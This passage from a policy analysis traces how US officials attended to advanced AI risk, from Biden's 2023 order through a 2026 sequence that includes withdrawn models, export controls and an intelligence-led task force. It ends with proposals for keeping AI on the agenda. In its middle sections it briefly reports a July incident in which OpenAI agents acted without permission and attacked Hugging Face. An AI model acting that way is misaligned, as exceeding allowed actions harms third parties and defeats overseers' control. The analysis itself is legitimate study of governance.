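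Responsibility was spread widely. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, chaired a new White House AI Council to oversee the work. At its first meeting, the national security team gave members a classified briefing on the international side, according to The Hill's *Biden administration holds first White House AI council meeting*. A new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department took on testing. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the bureau that Congress had put in charge of civilian computer security in 1987. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024.

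Reed's process and Sullivan's overlapped, and both treated AGI within a few years as what Sullivan calls a "distinct possibility". But officials talked about the danger differently in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Biden's senior officials came back to China in every background conversation and basically said nothing else mattered. This journalists' summary surely exaggerates, since officials also wrote rules on discrimination, which were not meant to beat China. But it suggests that, among themselves, officials found the need to beat China the most persuasive argument.

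### The memorandum of October 2024

A year later Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the first American strategy for AI in national security. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, described its three aims as keeping the lead in AI, using AI for national security, and building partnerships abroad. He stressed above all the danger that rivals would put AI to use faster. He told an audience of officers and officials that the country might have the strongest team and still lose by failing to "put it on the field".

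The memorandum made foreign threats to American AI companies a top intelligence priority, which meant more money and staff for countering theft. Agencies had to protect chip supplies, find easier ways to buy from AI companies, and follow new rules on risk, including human oversight. The AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release, looking for abilities that threatened national security.

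Sullivan argued that safety rules would help the country move faster, just as early safety standards had let trains run faster. This was a clever way to get caution into a document about a race, and the argument may often be true, since commanders won't rely on a system they distrust. But it doesn't cover cases where the safe course is to delay a model for a year.

A week before Sullivan left office, when he could no longer put anything on the agenda, reporters asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He named the speed at which AI would change the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

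### The reversal of 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. That day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones and, by its own figures, cost far less. The Republican platform had promised the rescission six months earlier, so DeepSeek's release can't explain it, but the release helped those who wanted fewer rules. In March, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was narrowing, and argued for less regulation.

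According to Time, the new administration's technology officials included investors who thought talk of existential danger was an excuse for censorship. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, warned that unnecessary regulation would let China win.

The testing institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and still tested for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it also had to assess foreign models. Testing was easier to keep than the reporting rules because it was voluntary and because the same office could assess both American and Chinese models. Testing also had support in Congress, where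 a bipartisan House task force had recommended better evaluations in December 2024 (House Science Committee, 2026).

The administration published its own strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Much of it was about removing obstacles, including a direction that agencies consider limiting funds to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. But the plan also retained testing for national security risks, supported screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and called for research on how to understand and control AI systems. It didn't mention AGI or the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told Time that most people in the administration thought the idea of a runaway "intelligence explosion" was overblown.

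| Measure | Main danger named | Who was responsible | What it required | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, 2018–21 | Falling behind China | Independent commissioners | Nothing, since it only advised | Closed |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Chinese military use | Commerce Department and NSC staff | Export licences | Partly relaxed |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Many, including loss of control | White House AI Council and Commerce Department | Reports from developers of the largest models | Rescinded |
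| NSM-25, 2024 | Losing the lead, theft and misuse | NSC staff and the agencies | Faster use of AI, with rules on risk | In force, though NSPM-11 later replaced it |
| Action plan, 2025 | Losing the race | Sacks and other White House advisers | Fewer obstacles, and some testing | In force |

The measures that named China mostly lasted longer than the 2023 order, the only one that named loss of control. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that the framing made the difference. The order was also the only measure that put new duties on American AI developers at home, and it had become a partisan symbol. A reporting rule that officials had justified as part of the race with China might have met the same opposition.

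In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan praises the Trump administration for making AI a higher priority for senior officials, but says it has largely abandoned safety except on biological weapons. Counting only meetings on AI would therefore miss the main change, which is the move away from safety.

### What the race frame gained and cost

The contest with China gave officials something definite to do. Sullivan says he acts on a risk only when he can see steps that government could take. He could restrict a chip by its speed, but he found the existential questions "too imponderable". He says he takes them seriously but feels less equipped to answer them. Advocates of a danger without a remedy had access to an unusually sympathetic national security adviser, but even he gave it lower priority than the problems he knew how to work on.

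The contest also brought money, though less for AI research than the commission had wanted. In one speech, Sullivan counted tens of billions of dollars in chip-making incentives among the administration's achievements, but complained that federal spending on non-defence research had fallen significantly that year. Under Trump, officials have used the race to justify greatly expanding energy production and limiting regulation, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*.

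The drawback was that any delay began to look as if it would help China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six more months of testing would cut the chance of an American AI catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20 to 30 per cent. The delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Somebody who thinks only about the race counts the ten-point rise in China's chances but overlooks the two-point fall in the risk of catastrophe.

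By the same calculation, racing and safety could help each other. If the United States were two years ahead, six months of testing might raise China's chance of taking the lead only from 5 to 6 per cent, and the delay would be worthwhile even if the catastrophe were only slightly more than half as bad as a Chinese lead. This is a good reason for people worried about AI itself to support chip controls. But it holds only if officials are willing to use part of the lead for caution, and neither administration said how much.

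Framing AI as a race didn't reliably protect the chip controls either. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip that the controls had blocked, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Sullivan's secret exercises had never included this possibility, an omission he called perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". His opponents also invoke the race. They want the world to run on American technology, and Nvidia's chief executive argues that the controls pushed China to develop its own. Sullivan, who is defending his own policy, replies that China announced its ambitions in chips years before the controls, and the order of events supports him.

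By January 2026 several groups on the right were fighting over AI policy. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, describes one that wanted to speed up development and three that worried about jobs, families and China respectively. The group worried about China opposed the chip sales. All four could say they wanted America to win, so the slogan was no longer enough to decide what the president should do.

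### The case for putting the race first

Some people who know the dangers of AI still think the race with China is the larger security question. Their best argument is that if America paused and China carried on, the danger would remain, and the most powerful systems would belong to a government that, in Sullivan's view, is less likely to accept limits on their use. He points out that China has planted malicious software in American water, electricity and pipeline systems, and is carrying out what he calls the largest peacetime military build-up in history. Because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the armed forces, he doubts that anyone could sell them chips for civilian purposes only.

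These are strong reasons to want a lead, and officials who hold this view aren't simply repeating what AI companies tell them. The argument is weaker as a reason to avoid all delay, because a system that its makers can't control would threaten Americans wherever it was built. Mark Beall argues the opposite in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, saying that AGI matters more than competition with China. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations says that nobody knows who is winning, and that a country that thinks it is losing its chance may act rashly to stop the other.

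Much depends on whether the United States and China can agree on limits while they compete. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risk. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and, by Sullivan's account, began to find common ground on biological weapons, on AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, and on keeping the technology from criminals and terrorists. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the two presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise didn't require either side to slow down, so it is weak evidence that they could agree to do so. In June 2025 Sullivan said he didn't know whether the talks would continue.

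## Advanced AI from April to December 2026

In March 2026 the US government tested AI models only if their makers agreed, and it had dropped the word "safety" from the testing office's name. By mid-June it had forced Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, to withdraw a model days after its release. No disaster had occurred between March and June. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from journalists, who often relied on unnamed officials who had an interest in criticising their rivals. The table lists the sources for each step.

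| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public | The company's announcement |
| April | The vice president and Treasury secretary questioned company heads, and the Treasury secretary met bank chiefs | Press reports |
| 17 April | The White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive | Unnamed people briefed on the meeting |
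| 21 May | Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order | His own remarks, and unnamed sources for the lobbying |
| 2 and 5 June | Trump signed a revised order, then a memorandum, NSPM-11 | The documents |
| Mid-June | The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic | A signed letter, and unnamed officials for the discussions |
| July | An incident involved OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Press reports |
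| September | Senior officials were reportedly meeting almost daily | A newspaper report |
| 29 September | The White House unveiled an accord with AI companies and another order | A public announcement |
| 15 October | A task force on "super intelligence" adopted its charter | A press report |
| Early December | The National Security Agency (NSA) warned about encryption | Published guidance, and unnamed sources for a disputed request to pause research |

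### From a warning to an order in two months

Anthropic said that Mythos was too powerful to release because of what hackers might do with it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes a new class of models that find software flaws extraordinarily fast.

Senior officials had some notice of Mythos. Before it came out, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of large technology companies about the security of their models, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices. On the day Mythos was announced, Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change".

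On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting the government in court. In Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), a Trump adviser said everyone was complaining, so the matter "got elevated to Susie".

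By early May officials were considering a formal review of new models, though some wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. The head of a group campaigning for stronger AI rules told Ramkumar and Schwartz of the Wall Street Journal that this was a "fundamental shift" in how the government saw its role. Wiles was more guarded in public, writing on 6 May that the administration was not "picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

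Trump cancelled the 21 May signing ceremony for the order a few hours before it was due to start. The order's most contentious part, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, was a voluntary arrangement for companies to let the White House examine models before release. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said he had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

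Twelve days later he signed a revised version, which kept the voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry figures had wanted 14, according to *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an account in a Chinese military newspaper. Sacks and his allies could therefore shorten the review but not remove the subject from the president's agenda.

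The order is mainly about hacking. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse where AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure would look for software flaws and decide which to repair first. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to review, with the help of a secret test that agencies had 60 days to design. The order did not require companies to get a licence.

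NSPM-11, a memo Trump signed on 5 June, told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that it also directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.

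### A voluntary system with a compulsory letter

The voluntary system lasted about ten days before officials resorted to compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released a model called Fable, with guardrails meant to prevent misuse. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users might be able to get round the guardrails. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback.

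According to three unnamed officials cited in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, met other senior officials the next morning to discuss the model, and officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then signed a letter imposing export controls, and Anthropic took down both Fable and Mythos.

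The White House soon asked OpenAI to delay its next model, GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages. Lutnick let Mythos return on a limited basis after Anthropic worked with the government. The June order gave nobody the power to block a release, but officials found that power in export rules that had until then mostly covered chips and other hardware. Since then, companies have had good reason to think that refusing a "voluntary" request could hurt their business.

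### Rogue agents and daily meetings

The OpenAI agents in the July incident alarmed officials because of what AI systems might do without permission, whereas with Mythos they had worried about what people might do with a model. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working on confidential safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House arranged to meet Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to a Reuters headline collected in PULSE's *White House Whipsaws Silicon Valley (and Itself) Over A.I. Rules* (2026).

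In September the Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials had "gathered almost daily in recent months" to discuss limits on AI. The report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), is the best public evidence of how much time senior officials gave the subject. If "almost daily" means four times a week, they would have met about 35 times in two months. Bush's cabinet-level principals held 33 meetings on all subjects in the months before the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is rough, because officials below cabinet rank may have attended many of the AI meetings and no released record confirms how many there were.

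A Taiwanese summary of the same report, *黃仁勳、祖克柏聯手擋監管！白宮驚爆AI內鬥* (沈, 2026), attributes the alarm to the risk of AI getting out of control and says that Trump's aides had split into two camps over regulation. Politico had counted three camps in May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). By October, Bessent and Wiles were quietly encouraging some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow development, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The Commerce Department and the White House technology office had also clashed over territory at a G20 meeting in early September, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

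Months of meetings among his advisers had not convinced Trump, the only person who could settle their argument. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that on 13 September he accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

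The accord of 29 September suited the president's views. Vance presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That morning, Gold (2026) had reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that a task force and a new AI chief might not be priorities. But within days Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead both the task force and AI policy.

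Clayton's group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, a period that would end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption. Scott Kupor, its co-chair and the head of the federal personnel office, told Curi that fixed rules could soon be out of date, and suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of the subject. He and other officials had considerable confidence in outside audits and reports to company boards, because companies can face serious legal trouble for misleading shareholders.

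Clayton is a striking choice because the intelligence director normally can't propose items for the Principals Committee. The task force lets him make recommendations directly to the president. But it is temporary, and its recommendations will compete with everything else that needs Trump's attention in February.

### The encryption warnings

Senior officials next heard about a little-known threat to encryption, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office that their progress towards breaking some of it was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that these private conversations had begun in the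 summer.

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had made such a request. Both accounts could be accurate, since another part of the administration might have made the request. The NSA's position is harder to reconcile with VandeHei's other main claim, that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He calls this something like "a secret regulatory regime".

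The evidence for the danger itself comes from named sources. In early December the NSA published a warning and instructions for moving to newer encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Clayton.

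This case complicates the idea that secrecy lets officials forget a threat. For months, hardly anyone outside the companies and the government knew about the problem, so no public pressure could build, but officials still acted. They probably did so because making and breaking codes is the NSA's job. Its staff could judge the companies' claims without waiting for a disaster, and nobody had to argue about who was responsible.

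### Why an administration opposed to regulation moved

Trump's remarks in May and September show that he had not come to support regulation. But Mythos seems to have allowed his advisers to start treating AI as a danger to banks and computer networks, which the government already protected. Shivaram reports that officials began to use the word "safety" only after Mythos, when they worried about attacks on the banking system. A threat to banks had also helped McConnell persuade George W. Bush in 2007, with the Treasury secretary's support. Bessent played a similar part in 2026, with the support of the heads of the largest banks.

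Anthropic's warning about Mythos was also hard to dismiss as hostility to technology, because the company had built the model and was giving up sales by withholding it. The announcement was good advertising too, and sceptical officials could have discounted it for that reason. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos by early May, so the problem clearly wasn't limited to one company's claims about its own product.

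In Kingdon's terms, officials also had a proposal ready when the problem arrived, and it didn't look much like regulation. The Commerce Department's testing office already had voluntary agreements with some companies, and in May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The proposal would extend this practice, so it required less of the president than a licensing law would have.

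Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the government's attention to AI in the spring. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of Americans in one survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that much of Trump's own movement favoured rules. But in May, Shivaram thought neither party had yet taken up the issue. Public support for regulation may have made the order easier to sign in June, but it doesn't explain why officials started drafting it in April.

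### Why the Treasury led and the NSC did not

Bessent had no general responsibility for AI, and Horizon notes that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier. But the department is responsible for the security of the financial system, so he could treat the danger as a Treasury matter as soon as it threatened banks. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy either. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, she was receptive to Bessent's concerns, and as chief of staff she could bring in any department. Cairncross's cyber office, which has only a few dozen staff, reportedly did much of the drafting.

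The June order assigns no role to the NSC, whose cyber staff were reportedly not central to the drafting. But Axios listed the NSC in May among the offices pushing for an agreement with the companies, and NSPM-11 assigns Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, to review several documents before publication.

The National Security Council played a small role, probably partly because its staff was cut in 2025 and Rubio was also serving as secretary of state. Under Biden, Jake Sullivan had a technology directorate and led much of the policy himself. The Pentagon would normally have a large say in a security matter, but it was in a legal fight with the company at the centre of this one. Participants in the April meeting tried to keep that dispute separate, which was easier with the Treasury in charge.

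The war with Iran competed for the same officials' time. It had been going on for almost seven weeks when Wiles met Amodei, and it was still a major issue at the November elections. The public record doesn't show which meetings on either subject officials shortened or cancelled, so nobody can measure how much one displaced the other. The war may have affected which officials took up AI more than whether any did. Rubio was part of the small group that advised Trump on Iran, whereas Bessent and Lutnick had more reason to spend their time on banks and exports. Wiles was the exception to this division, and probably had the least time to spare, because she was often the last person Trump consulted before any major decision.

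Most of the reported meetings on AI were organized around the chief of staff rather than the NSC, so a future researcher who counts the NSC's agendas for 2026, as Snyder did for the Cold War, will probably underestimate how much attention AI received.

This arrangement caused problems. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The lead role also kept shifting. Lutnick gained influence in June with his letter to Anthropic, although the order signed ten days earlier had given his department only a consulting role. By October, Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews. Its testing office was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in eighteen months. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that staff there had been asked to report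 informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

Senior attention to AI also depended heavily on one person. Susie Wiles had been the "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. She resigned after Republicans lost Congress in the midterm elections, and Stephen Miller replaced her as chief of staff on 9 November (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*). Her departure had no obvious connection to AI. Miller may be just as willing to spend time on AI, since he already oversaw cyber matters, but he also favours a harder line on Iran and immigration, which both take up a lot of time.

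### A focusing event without a disaster

Mythos had much the same effect as one of Birkland's focusing events. It harmed nobody, which his definition allows, but it fits the definition imperfectly because Vance and Bessent were asking questions before the public heard of the model. Still, officials couldn't choose whether to publicise the danger, because a private company had already done so.

A company's decision to withhold a model doesn't always have this effect. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but the White House made no comparable response. GPT-2 could produce plausible false text, a vague danger that no department was responsible for preventing. In 2026 the banks knew what they could lose and had access to a cabinet secretary. This supports Birkland's view that organised groups matter as much as the event.

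The sequence also fits Jones and Baumgartner's friction model, with years of unanswered warnings followed by an order, a memorandum and export controls in about two weeks. But Mythos was a large shock, and a government with no backlog of ignored warnings might have reacted the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study a similar shock in a country that had acted on the earlier warnings.

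The June order took about two months, compared with fifteen for Reagan's directive after *WarGames* and about eight for Bush's cyber security plan. Anthropic did not have to persuade officials that a hypothetical attack was possible, because officials could ask to see what the model did. This may be the most useful lesson for the analyst warning about satellite timing signals. If engineers can make a spare substation clock fail in front of a deputy secretary, the demonstration may be more persuasive than a year of memoranda.

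The Copenhagen School's test gives a clearer result here than it did for computer attacks in the 1990s. In 2026 the government used export controls to take an American company's product off the market, which goes well beyond how it usually treats software. But the audience that had to accept the claim was very small, and it accepted the claim about hacking much more readily than other claims about AI.

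### Which dangers rose and which lagged

| Danger | What brought it to officials | Who was responsible | Main response by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mythos | Treasury, NSA and the cyber offices | The June order and export controls |
| Broken encryption | Private reports from the companies | NSA | A public warning and instructions |
| Loss of control | The July incident | No clear owner before Clayton's task force | Confidential measures agreed with companies |
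| Biological weapons | No comparable demonstration | Mainly the Commerce testing office | Nothing in the June order |

Loss of control is the most revealing case because, unlike biology, it involved a real incident. Senior officials seem to have spent a good deal of time on it during the summer. But time is only one of the four things people mean by attention, and the incident led to less visible action than Mythos had. Similarly, in the late 1990s, Moonlight Maze was a more serious intrusion than Solar Sunrise but led to less change in Washington.

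One reason is probably that no agency had a ready answer. Officials who worry about hacking can order repairs, and those who worry about encryption can tell companies to install a new standard. Sullivan had faced the same problem under Biden, and Bessent's colleagues also had a president who considered the worst version of the danger a hoax. This is uncertain because confidential measures could be stricter than anything the White House has published.

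Biology has lagged because the June order followed a scare about hacking, so it gave jobs to the offices that deal with hacking. Horizon cites Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, as expecting biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, and adds that many people doubt it. If he is right, different offices, such as the Energy Department's laboratories, would have to take the lead. A demonstration would also be much harder to arrange, because nobody can safely check a design for a pathogen by releasing it, the way engineers check a software flaw by attacking a test computer.

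### The objections

Sacks argued that by restricting its best models, the United States was abandoning the strategy that would beat China. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He had a point about timing, because two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American ones at cyber tasks. Restricting American models would therefore not keep such abilities away from hackers for long.

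But a short review of each new model would not keep shrinking the American lead if companies can work on the next model in the meantime. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and the government holds each new model for 30 days. Every release comes a month late, so the lead falls to five months after the first review, and it is still five months after the tenth. The loss could grow if companies need customers' money or feedback to build the next model. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, said that the pressure of constantly overtaking one another had driven the companies' progress. If he is right, Sacks's argument is a strong one against long or unpredictable delays. It is still a weak argument against the clearinghouse, which is more useful if Chinese models can find the same flaws.

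The race with China was also a reason for caution on encryption. Officials reportedly wanted the companies to pause because China might obtain a breakthrough made in an American laboratory. An official who cares only about winning the race could favour faster work on most AI but slower work on anything China could steal and use immediately.

Investors and executives complained more about the lack of clear rules than about regulation itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". This criticism seems fair, since within a month the administration had cancelled an order, signed a voluntary one and then forced a model off the market. Leaving decisions to a few senior officials let the government respond in a day, but it also gave companies a strong reason to call those officials, as Zuckerberg and Musk had done in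 May.

Other sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos was overstated. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Orange Cyberdefense later found no extortion hacks that AI had run automatically, which also counts against the most frightening predictions from the spring.

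Epoch AI's figure is a reason for officials to stay calm, but a weaker reason for them not to act. If Mythos was seven months early, they would have faced a similar model by about November even if Anthropic had never built it. Because of the alarm, they had those months to repair software and decide who was in charge. They made some progress on the repairs, but by November they had changed the person in charge of AI at the White House and were still waiting for the task force to recommend who should regulate AI.

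## Proposals for keeping advanced AI on the agenda

Jay Clayton's task force on AI is due to finish in February 2027, and nothing obliges senior officials to keep meeting about the subject afterwards. Think tanks and members of Congress have proposed several ways to sustain the attention AI received in 2026. Governments have tried most of these ideas on other threats, so there is some evidence about which might work.

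### A senior owner in the White House

At the start of Biden's term, Brookings proposed two remedies for the NSC's inconsistent coverage of technology. One was to appoint a deputy national security adviser for technology, who would oversee the cyber directorate and a new directorate for emerging technology. The new staff would lead the working-level committees on the subject, and some would also hold posts at the National Economic Council or the White House science office.

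An analyst with a warning about AI would then know whom to call, and the warning would have a sponsor close to the official who controls the principals' agenda. Biden tried something very similar when he made Anne Neuberger deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology and Sullivan set up his technology directorate. The chip controls of 2022 and the AI memorandum of 2024 suggest that the arrangement worked. But Sullivan already wanted to spend time on technology, so it is hard to tell how much the structure helped. The arrangement also didn't last, since Trump's AI order of June 2026 gave the NSC no role.

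The second remedy was to put the experts in the departments and leave the NSC a small supporting role. This would take longer to set up, but Brookings expected it to outlast a single administration. The history of computer attacks supports that view, because the Pentagon's task force survived while the White House cyber post lapsed. But no department can settle a dispute with another, as the Treasury, Commerce and the national cyber director's office found in 2026.

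The best arrangement is probably a permanent staff in a department and one person in the White House who can raise its findings. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) propose something similar in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They would make the Commerce Department's testing office the lead agency on AI risks and create a working group under the NSC and the White House science office. Their model is the Cyber Response Group, which dates from 2016 and meets regularly even when there is no crisis, so nobody has to be persuaded to schedule a meeting. But joint leadership is a weakness. Obama's cyber coordinator also had two bosses, and the job was vacant for half a year.

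A dedicated office can also isolate its subject. If the technology deputy is responsible for AI, the officials who handle Iran or disease may stop thinking about it. Brookings acknowledged that "emerging technology" was a clumsy category because a disinformation campaign, for example, also concerns experts on the region it comes from. Staff who hold two posts would help, though they would slow decisions.

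CSIS proposes that the NSC staff use a language model that draws on the records of past committee meetings to summarise old arguments, draft questions for departments and suggest options. It does not propose making anyone responsible for the issue. The model would reduce the work of preparing a new matter for discussion, which is an obstacle for a small staff. By Herbert Simon's reasoning, however, it would help the principals only if they ended up with less to read. The archive of past meetings may be more useful than the model, because new officials could look up which warnings their predecessors had left undecided.

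### An office that a president can't close with a memo

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in the House, would establish the Commerce testing office by law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would also move the office out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and authorise $100 million a year for it. A president could no longer abolish the office without Congress, and its director would report through one less layer of superiors.

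This approach has limits. A law required the pandemic office to exist, but it had no staff for about a year. Authorising money doesn't provide it, because Congress has to appropriate it separately. The testing office gets about $10 million a year in appropriations, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the testing office's funding for fiscal 2026 at $15 million, but that includes part of a loan.

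Egan and colleagues estimate that the office needs $59.2 million a year, which would pay for 100 staff, outside contracts and computing. Even then it would struggle to hire. The top salary in its evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

The testing office has one advantage over the pandemic office, because companies that want to release a model are waiting for its reviews and would complain if it stopped responding. Hardly anyone needed the pandemic office on an ordinary day. If Peters and Hogwood were right that government bodies survive partly because they acquire clients, regular work may protect the testing office better than a law would. The danger is that an office whose main clients are AI companies will start to adopt their views.

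### An indicator that forces a meeting

The chair of the Principals Committee can keep a warning off the agenda without giving a reason. Officials would remove this veto if they agreed in advance on an indicator, meaning evidence that requires a meeting. Egan and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which certain events would trigger a detailed report to Congress. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for AI that does AI research, beyond which the government would encourage companies to move people and computing power to safer work.

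The table shows how such a rule might work for AI research. It is an invented example.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| What to measure | The longest software task, in hours of human work, that the best models complete at least half the time |
| Threshold | Growth of 60 per cent in three months |
| Who measures it | The Commerce testing office and Britain's AI Security Institute, separately |
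| Who must meet | The Principals Committee, within ten days |
| What they must decide | Whether to leave the rules alone, make people approve each AI-run experiment, or limit the computing power used for them |
| If they don't decide | Human approval becomes compulsory for 90 days |

The 64-hour threshold is based on the past trend. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can do has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a model that can do a 40-hour task in January should be able to do a task of about 54 hours in April. If progress became twice as fast, it could do one of about 72 hours. The threshold lies between these two figures.

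Requiring two testers to agree reduces false alarms, just as requiring a second independent source does with terrorist plots, but it also misses more real changes. If each tester independently spots a real speed-up 80 per cent of the time, both will spot it in the same quarter only 64 per cent of the time. An unnecessary meeting takes up only an hour or two of the principals' time, so it might be better to let one tester call the meeting and require both to agree before human approval becomes compulsory.

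The testers could well disagree. In August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own figures suggested that progress had sped up, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent change. The rule would also have to cover unreleased models, since one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not yet been released.

The Pentagon has long worked under a similar rule for expensive weapons. Under the Nunn–McCurdy law, if the cost per unit of a major weapon rises 50 per cent above the original estimate, the programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies to Congress that it is essential and meets several other tests. In 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile even though its estimated cost had risen by 81 per cent. The law forces officials to decide whether to continue a programme, but most programmes are certified and survive.

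A threat rating has much less effect if it doesn't require anyone to act. When Cofer Black rated the al-Qaeda threat at 7 out of 10 in 2001, no rule required anyone to take particular steps at that level.

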